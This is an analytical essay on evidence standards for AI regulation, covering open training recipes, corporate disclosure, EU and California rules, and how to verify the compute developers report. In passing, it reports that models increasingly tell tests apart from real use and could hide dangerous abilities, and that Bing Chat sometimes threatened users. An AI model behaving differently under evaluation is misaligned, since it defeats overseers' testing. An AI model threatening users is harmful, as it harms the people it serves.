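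Companies that publish their training recipes often have reasons to do so, such as having fewer chips or wanting outside contributors, that set them apart from companies that don't publish. These differences matter most when a recipe is used as evidence of what closed developers actually do. They matter little when the question is whether anyone can do something, because even an unusual developer's example shows that it is possible.

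Compulsory disclosure reduces the problem. MiniMax and Z.ai had to report their research spending when they listed their shares, whether or not the numbers were flattering. However, these figures cover only companies that chose to go public.

### How much proof each kind of rule needs

Evidence that justifies asking a company questions may be far too weak to justify fining it. The difference comes from the costs of being wrong. Let C be the cost of imposing a rule that turns out to be unnecessary, and H the harm from failing to impose a necessary one. If p is the probability that the rule is necessary, imposing it has an expected error cost of (1 − p) × C, and not imposing it has an expected error cost of p × H. Imposing the rule is the better choice when:

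p > C / (C + H)

If a needless review costs $1 million and a missed danger costs $99 million, a probability of danger just above 1% is enough to justify the review. If a ban would destroy $100 million of useful business to prevent harm of the same size, the probability has to exceed 50%. Nobody can estimate C and H this precisely for AI, but the formula shows why a single standard of proof for all AI rules would be a mistake. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly argues that the evidence required should depend on how severe an error would be, who would suffer from it and whether it is reversible.

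| Kind of rule | Cost of imposing it wrongly | Cost of wrongly doing without it | What an open recipe can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for closer review | Paperwork and testing for one developer | A dangerous model goes unnoticed | A reason to look |
| General duty | Expense for every developer, hardest on small ones | Developers skip a useful precaution | Evidence that the practice is feasible, and its cost |
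| Ban | Lost products and research | A serious harm continues | Evidence that developers have an alternative |
| Penalty against a named firm | Punishment of an innocent company | A guilty company keeps its gains | An answer to the defence that compliance was impossible |

EU law already has a low standard for starting a review. Under *Article 90* of the AI Act, a scientific panel of experts who advise the regulator may send the Commission's AI Office a formal alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. According to *Recital 163*, an alert can lead to an investigation, and the panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from the developer. Because an alert could have consequences for the company, the procedural rules on EUR-Lex require at least a simple majority of the panel to support it.

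V3's recipe gives the panel a good reason not to dismiss a closed model just because its compute is below the threshold. The panel would still need evidence about a particular closed model, such as unusually strong test results, to suspect it. If the Commission then requests information, the developer's answers should be more reliable than a voluntary disclosure, because under *Article 91* the request must state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

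A review can also start with few demands and add more only if the early results are worrying. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) connect this approach to the EU principle of proportionality. Several of them work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. Under the principle, a measure must be suitable (effective enough for a legitimate aim), necessary (no equally effective measure is less restrictive) and balanced (the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit).

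They apply the principle to the risk that someone uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. A regulator could require tests in this order:

1. HonestCyberEval shows the model code with planted flaws. It is cheap to run, and a model that fails with so much help is unlikely to succeed in real conditions.
2. If the model does well, BountyBench tests it in conditions closer to those of professional security work, at greater cost.
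3. If doubts remain, CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of flaws. It appears to be the most expensive of the three.

If nobody has yet estimated a model's risk, Mougan and colleagues suggest using early indicators, such as its training data and development techniques, to choose the first test. A training disclosure would be very useful for this, even if it had far too little detail to prove anything. The weak point of this approach is its assumption that a model's failure on an easy test is reassuring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models are distinguishing tests from real use more often, so testers could miss dangerous abilities.

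A general duty needs stronger evidence, especially of similarity, because it applies to every developer in a class. Bommasani and colleagues cite seat belts as a safety requirement that did not impair the product. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in all new cars from 1968. One manufacturer had shown that the belt was feasible, and there was little reason to think it would fail in another company's car. A data filter is harder to generalize from, because one that works on a small model may not work on a model that can infer the missing knowledge.

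Lawmakers must also be able to revise a duty once the recipe behind it goes out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes this point about legal definitions of frontier AI, warning that a metric that works now may work less well in a year.

Bans require even more evidence, because the losses can be large and hard to reverse. If a government wanted to ban training on unlicensed text, the Comma models would show that developers have an alternative, though one well behind current models. They can't show that a ban would do little harm to the leading companies or that a milder rule, such as honouring opt-outs, would fail.

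A regulator cannot justify penalizing a firm on the basis of another company's recipe. It has to know what the firm itself did, and even a very similar developer may have behaved differently. An open recipe could still help define what a careful company would have done. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proposes letting courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of other developers.

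### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Researchers disagree about how high these standards should be while AI companies control much of the evidence. The dispute became prominent in California in September 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models, and argued that AI rules should be based on empirical evidence. That month he asked academic and policy leaders Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes for the report that Bommasani and colleagues completed in June 2025.

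Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and one of the report's two lead writers, had already published an article with sixteen colleagues in 2024 calling for science- and evidence-based AI policy. They argued that the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. The criticism by Casper and colleagues in February 2025 responds to that article, not to the final California report.

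Casper and colleagues accept the use of evidence but argue that a high standard of proof favours inaction when the companies facing regulation decide what the public learns. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published an account of the technical and management decisions behind them. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid creating such records. Casper and colleagues quote a guide for businesses warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later help someone sue the company. If companies don't record dangers, a regulator that waits for documents will be slow to act.

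Casper and colleagues' second argument is that the available evidence is skewed towards harms that are familiar and easy to measure. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and engineers discounted the warnings partly because of that record. Casper and colleagues also point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which delayed regulation for years by insisting that the science was unsettled.

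They also accuse the 2024 article of a conflict of interest. Five of its seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta, had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not list. A later note acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them. Two of the five, Li and Percy Liang, later worked on the California report. The omission was a serious lapse, though it does not show that the argument was wrong.

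### What each side answers

The California report accepts much of this criticism. Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as evidence, along with harms that have already happened. They note that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause enormous harm. They also discuss the tobacco and oil industries at length. ExxonMobil's own researchers projected global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The report concludes that governments should verify what companies tell them, and recommends more public disclosure, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

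Some commenters on the draft thought the comparison unfair because AI companies voluntarily publish safety reports and test results. The authors reply that they are not attributing the same motives to AI companies, and that it is not yet clear whether the companies' public commitments will lead to real accountability.

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, should help scientists reach agreed positions for policymakers. He acknowledges that the AI industry has a clear interest in the rules and helps fund the conference, but thinks the organisers could manage this as they already manage conflicts of interest in peer review. He concedes that a search for consensus can play down extreme possibilities, which are also the risks on which AI experts disagree most.

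Casper and colleagues divide rules into two kinds. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, and process rules govern how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register a model or report a risk assessment. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule would produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen such process measures.

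They answer the objection that these would be too burdensome by saying that the biggest developers have already promised to do the most demanding ones. Another objection is that the information could lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that people in a democracy should not be protected from knowing about the products they use.

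Their argument is weakest on cost. They call the downside of registering models above a compute threshold "practically negligible", which may be true, but registration is only one item on a much longer list. A promise from OpenAI or Google is also weak evidence of what a small developer can afford. Collecting reports costs governments money too. The California report cites an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency would spend billions of dollars over ten years on handling mandatory incident reports, although its authors expect the benefits to be far greater. The line between the two kinds of rule is also not always clear. A duty to filter training data looks like a process rule because it governs how a developer works, but it also changes what information the finished model contains.

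The two sides differ less on policy than their titles suggest. Both want companies to disclose more and outsiders to test models. Casper and colleagues think compute thresholds may be the only workable option until governments can evaluate models well, while the California authors would use them only as an easy first filter, if at all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of points on which AI researchers around the world agree, likewise recommends that policymakers set up reporting by frontier developers to generate evidence. Bommasani and Casper both helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes the underlying problem as a dilemma in which acting early could entrench ineffective rules and waiting could leave society exposed.

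Mougan and colleagues note that work on evidence-based AI policy leaves open how much effort a regulator may legally demand of developers, and their own proportionality tests still depend on judgement.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. The researchers think this conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, and they suspect those calls may be a way to delay regulation.

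In the same results, Tran and colleagues found little sign that companies swamp regulators with technical material, as some fear, through comments alone. They note that companies can also use lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. Counting citations is also a rough measure. The researchers excluded reports attached to a comment, so a company that attached its own test results would appear to have offered little evidence.

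Casper's side has the better argument about rules that require information, because such rules are usually easy to correct and closed developers have the facts. Bommasani's caution is more persuasive for bans and other rules that are hard to reverse. If regulators demanded strong proof for every rule, they would depend even more on open recipes, which are often the only detailed accounts they can read, and the unusual developers that publish them would set expectations for the rest of the industry. A regulator can ask a closed developer how its training differs from DeepSeek's or the Allen Institute's without first proving that it is the same.

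## How policy use affects disclosure, and what regulators can require instead

Publishing a training recipe is voluntary, so a developer that regrets it can leave the details out next time. DeepSeek had some reason for regret, since within weeks of publication analysts were using its V3 report to argue for restricting the H20.

Even a small risk that a disclosure will contribute to costly regulation can outweigh the benefits of publishing. Suppose a company gains $1 million worth of publicity and free advice from outside engineers by naming its chips. If the disclosure also has a 5% chance of helping to bring about a rule that costs the company $50 million, the expected loss is $2.5 million, so the company is better off not naming them.

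Erben and colleagues warn that companies might choose what they disclose, and when, to influence where a regulator sets its compute threshold. A company that wanted a higher threshold could publicise its large models that turned out to be harmless and withhold information about the rest.

If policymakers treated silence as a bad sign, companies with nothing to hide would in principle have a reason to publish. But almost every company also has competitive reasons for secrecy, so a company may stay silent whether or not it has something to hide.

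### DeepSeek before and after the chip dispute

DeepSeek disclosed the chips and GPU-hours it used to train V3, but did not do so for V4 sixteen months later. The argument over its chips may have made the company cautious, but two reports from one company cannot establish the cause, and some details don't fit that explanation.

DeepSeek published R1's GPU-hours and acknowledged having A100s in September 2025, five months after the House committee's hostile report. Political attention had not frightened the company into silence by then.

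The V4 report still gives the parameter count and training tokens, from which an outsider can estimate training compute. That estimate puts V4-Pro just below the EU threshold, so a company trying to hide from European regulators would have been unwise to publish the figures. DeepSeek left out the hardware, which matters more to the American officials who enforce chip export controls. The omission therefore fits a fear of export controls better than a fear of compute thresholds.

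Competition is a less obvious explanation, because *DeepSeek-V4* helps rivals in many ways. It gives the equations for the model's new design and links to a program for overlapping communication with calculation. It also advises chip makers that one gigabyte per second of bandwidth between chips is enough for every 6.1 trillion operations per second. Still, competitors could learn from a chip count how much computing power DeepSeek has. Mozilla estimates that open models are only about four months behind closed ones, so developers of open models have a competitive position to protect. DeepSeek also may not have wanted Beijing to know how much it still relied on Nvidia, because the government wants Chinese companies to use domestic chips.

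### What the Transparency Index shows

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best evidence on whether other companies have become more secretive. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, of which 34 cover the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use. The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources, partly with an AI agent. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

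The table gives results for nine of the thirteen companies. The totals for DeepSeek and Alibaba come from the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

| Company | Total (of 100) | Compute (of 9) | Sources of data (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 9 | 12 |
| Writer | 72 | 9 | 7 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 2 | 11 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 0 | 3 |
| Google | 41 | 1 | 4 |
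| OpenAI | 35 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek (R1) | 32 | 4 | 2 |
| Meta | 31 | 2 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 1 | 2 |

DeepSeek came third on compute despite its low total score. That result is for R1 and predates V4, which would lose at least the point for hardware.

Much of the 17-point fall in the average total since 2024 comes from changes to the index. Only nine questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers marked some of the others more strictly. They also added four companies, all of which scored below the new average. The nine companies in both editions fell by an average of only five or six points, based on the published changes. A more worrying sign is that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

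Some companies clearly withdrew information. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs reported training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP for an earlier model but gave no figure for its newer one. Fear of the EU threshold is a poor explanation for AI21's omission, since a model trained with ten times as much compute as the earlier one would still have been below the threshold.

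IBM and Writer became much more open over the same period, so regulation did not push every company towards secrecy. They also risked less by disclosing. IBM estimated that its 8-billion-parameter model cost $10 million in total, including $2 million for the final pretraining run, and a model that small is unlikely to attract a regulator's attention. Wan and colleagues point out that developers disclose the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most.

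When companies explained why they withheld information, they mostly cited competition. Anthropic gave this reason for 27 of the 100 questions. Google argued that a FLOP total, combined with other details, could reveal its methods to competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. A company avoiding regulators would be unlikely to say so, but Google's reason is plausible because anyone who knows a model's compute and size can estimate how much data it was trained on.

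Lawsuits probably discourage disclosure for the same reason regulation can. Wan and colleagues think copyright cases give developers a reason not to describe their training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Customers can have the opposite effect. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points on the resources questions as other companies, perhaps because business customers ask what is in the product.

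Policy use is a plausible reason for some of the secrecy, particularly DeepSeek's silence about V4's hardware, but competition and lawsuits could account for most of what the index measures. Whatever the reason, a regulator that needs the information would be better off requiring it.

### What EU law requires

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation must cover the model's design, training compute, training time and energy consumption. The Act does not require developers to publish it, so competitors need not see it.

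A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the compute threshold or will pass it. Erben and colleagues compare six moments when a developer might be said to "know" this. The earliest is when the company plans its infrastructure, three to twelve months before training, but its compute estimates are then very uncertain. The latest is the end of training, when the total is exact but regulators can no longer intervene before training finishes.

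The authors recommend notification when the company commits its chips to the main run, at most two weeks before training starts. By then the company would have a detailed description of the cluster, an expected utilisation, and a shortest and longest planned running time, which the regulator could use to check its estimate. They cite Meta's published report on Llama 3 as an example of the documentation they have in mind, so an open recipe can serve as a model for a confidential filing. The Llama 3 report does, however, lack full information about the data and the schedule.

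Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit has 36 staff, which is very few if dozens of models exceed the threshold. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026. It relies on the code of practice instead, but following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta had not signed the code when Wan and colleagues published the index, so they have to demonstrate compliance another way.

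Open-source models get a partial exemption. Under Article 53(2), a developer does not have to prepare the technical documentation if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

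This creates a problem for models close to the threshold. If V4-Pro is just below it and its licence qualifies, DeepSeek doesn't have to document the compute total that determines which side the model is on, though the AI Office could still ask for the figure.

The exemption is narrower elsewhere in the Act. When a company builds a high-risk system using another supplier's components, it and the supplier must agree in writing on what information the supplier will provide. The amended text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excuses suppliers of open-source tools from this duty, but not suppliers of general-purpose models.

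### What California makes developers publish

SB 53 requires developers to publish more than the AI Act does, but almost nothing about training. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, lists what a developer must publish when it releases a model above the law's compute threshold: the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers above the law's $500 million revenue limit must also publish their framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

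The law does not require anyone to publish the amount of compute, the chips or the data, so outsiders have trouble telling whether a developer that files no report had to file one. The Department of Technology could help, since it must consider whether outsiders can verify the law's definitions when it recommends changes to them.

Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies that can be fined.

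Some reports go only to the state. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone's life is in imminent danger. These reports are exempt from public records requests, so officials may learn much that independent researchers can't check.

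### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI, which scored no points on compute in the index, have begun to let outsiders see more of their work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. It cannot veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

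OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

An evaluator with this kind of access could check claims that open recipes cannot settle, such as whether a closed developer filtered its training data. But METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it, whereas a bank examiner works for a public authority and has a legal right to inspect. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may also hesitate to publish damaging findings. A regulator could use these reports as evidence, but would need its own power to ask questions outside the agreed scope.

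### Checking what a developer reports

A developer can give false information to a regulator as well as to the public. Erben and colleagues describe several ways to check reported compute or find undeclared training runs.

| Method | What it could catch | What it would miss | Legal power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two estimates of compute | Mistakes and clumsy under-reporting | False figures designed to agree | The AI Act's existing powers to request information |
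| Cloud providers' records | Runs much larger than declared | Runs on a developer's own chips or split between providers | New duties for cloud companies, or their consent |
| Monitoring large clusters | Undeclared computing capacity | Smaller clusters, and what a cluster is used for | Reporting duties for owners and chip sellers |
| Flagging unexpectedly strong models | Compute that is far too low for the results | Models that their developers make look weaker | None for public models; a right of access for others |
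| Protecting whistleblowers | Deliberate fraud and hidden runs | Anything that insiders don't know or won't report | Protection where the employee works |

The easiest check is to compare the compute estimated from hardware with the compute estimated from parameters, as outsiders did for V3. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. That test is so loose that a company could report 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, for a run whose chip-hours implied 5 × 10^25, and still pass because the figures differ by less than a factor of six.

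Energy use provides a third estimate. At 700 watts per GPU, V3's reported GPU-hours would have used about 2 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling. A company that made up its GPU-hours would also have to make up a matching energy figure, which is harder if the regulator can get the electricity bill from someone else.

Cloud providers can help check a developer's account of its training compute because they already keep records for billing. A customer that rents tens of thousands of connected chips for two months is probably training a large model, and the rental gives an upper limit on its compute. Of the thirteen companies in the index, nine said whose chips they used, but seven of those, including DeepSeek, used their own, so no separate cloud company can confirm their accounts. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would also need foreign governments to cooperate. Erben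 and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud provider for records to prove that it has complied.

Governments could also require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. President Biden's 2023 executive order included such a rule for foreign customers training highly capable models. It also required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which had about one-fiftieth of that capacity, so the rule would have missed a cluster like it. A regulator would have to track clusters as small as about 3,700 H100s to find every developer that could reach the EU threshold in three months, assuming 35% utilisation. There are far more clusters of that size, and they are easier to hide from satellites. Erben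 and colleagues think the more intrusive kinds of monitoring may be best kept as a last resort, for high-risk companies suspected of persistent fraud.

The performance check estimates a model's training compute from its test results, since larger training runs tend to produce better ones. A regulator can use it to look for models that did better than their reported compute would predict. Such a result is a good reason to ask for the other evidence, but it doesn't justify a fine. A regulator using Llama 3.1 405B as a yardstick would have suspected DeepSeek of grossly under-reporting V3's compute, and a distilled model would raise the same suspicion even if its developer had reported compute accurately.

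Whistleblowers are probably the best way to catch a company that falsifies all its figures consistently. Under the AI Act, the EU's general whistleblower directive covers people who report violations of the Act. SB 53's new protections against retaliation cover only employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who ran the training cluster and knew the real compute total might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law would still apply.

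Researchers have also proposed chips that log their own activity for inspectors to read. These logs could help inspectors catch both false reports and undeclared training runs, but the technology isn't ready, and it would need the cooperation of chip makers and governments around the world.

### Developers abroad

Most of these methods are weakest against a company like DeepSeek, which owns its chips and keeps them in China. European law cannot effectively protect an employee there, and neither the EU nor the US can count on the Chinese authorities to hand over electricity or sales records. The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so the AI Office can ask DeepSeek for its compute figures, but the Office would struggle to collect a fine from a company with little revenue or property in Europe.

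The AI Office could test DeepSeek's models without the company's help, because the weights are public. Public weights also limit what the office can do if the company refuses to answer. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.
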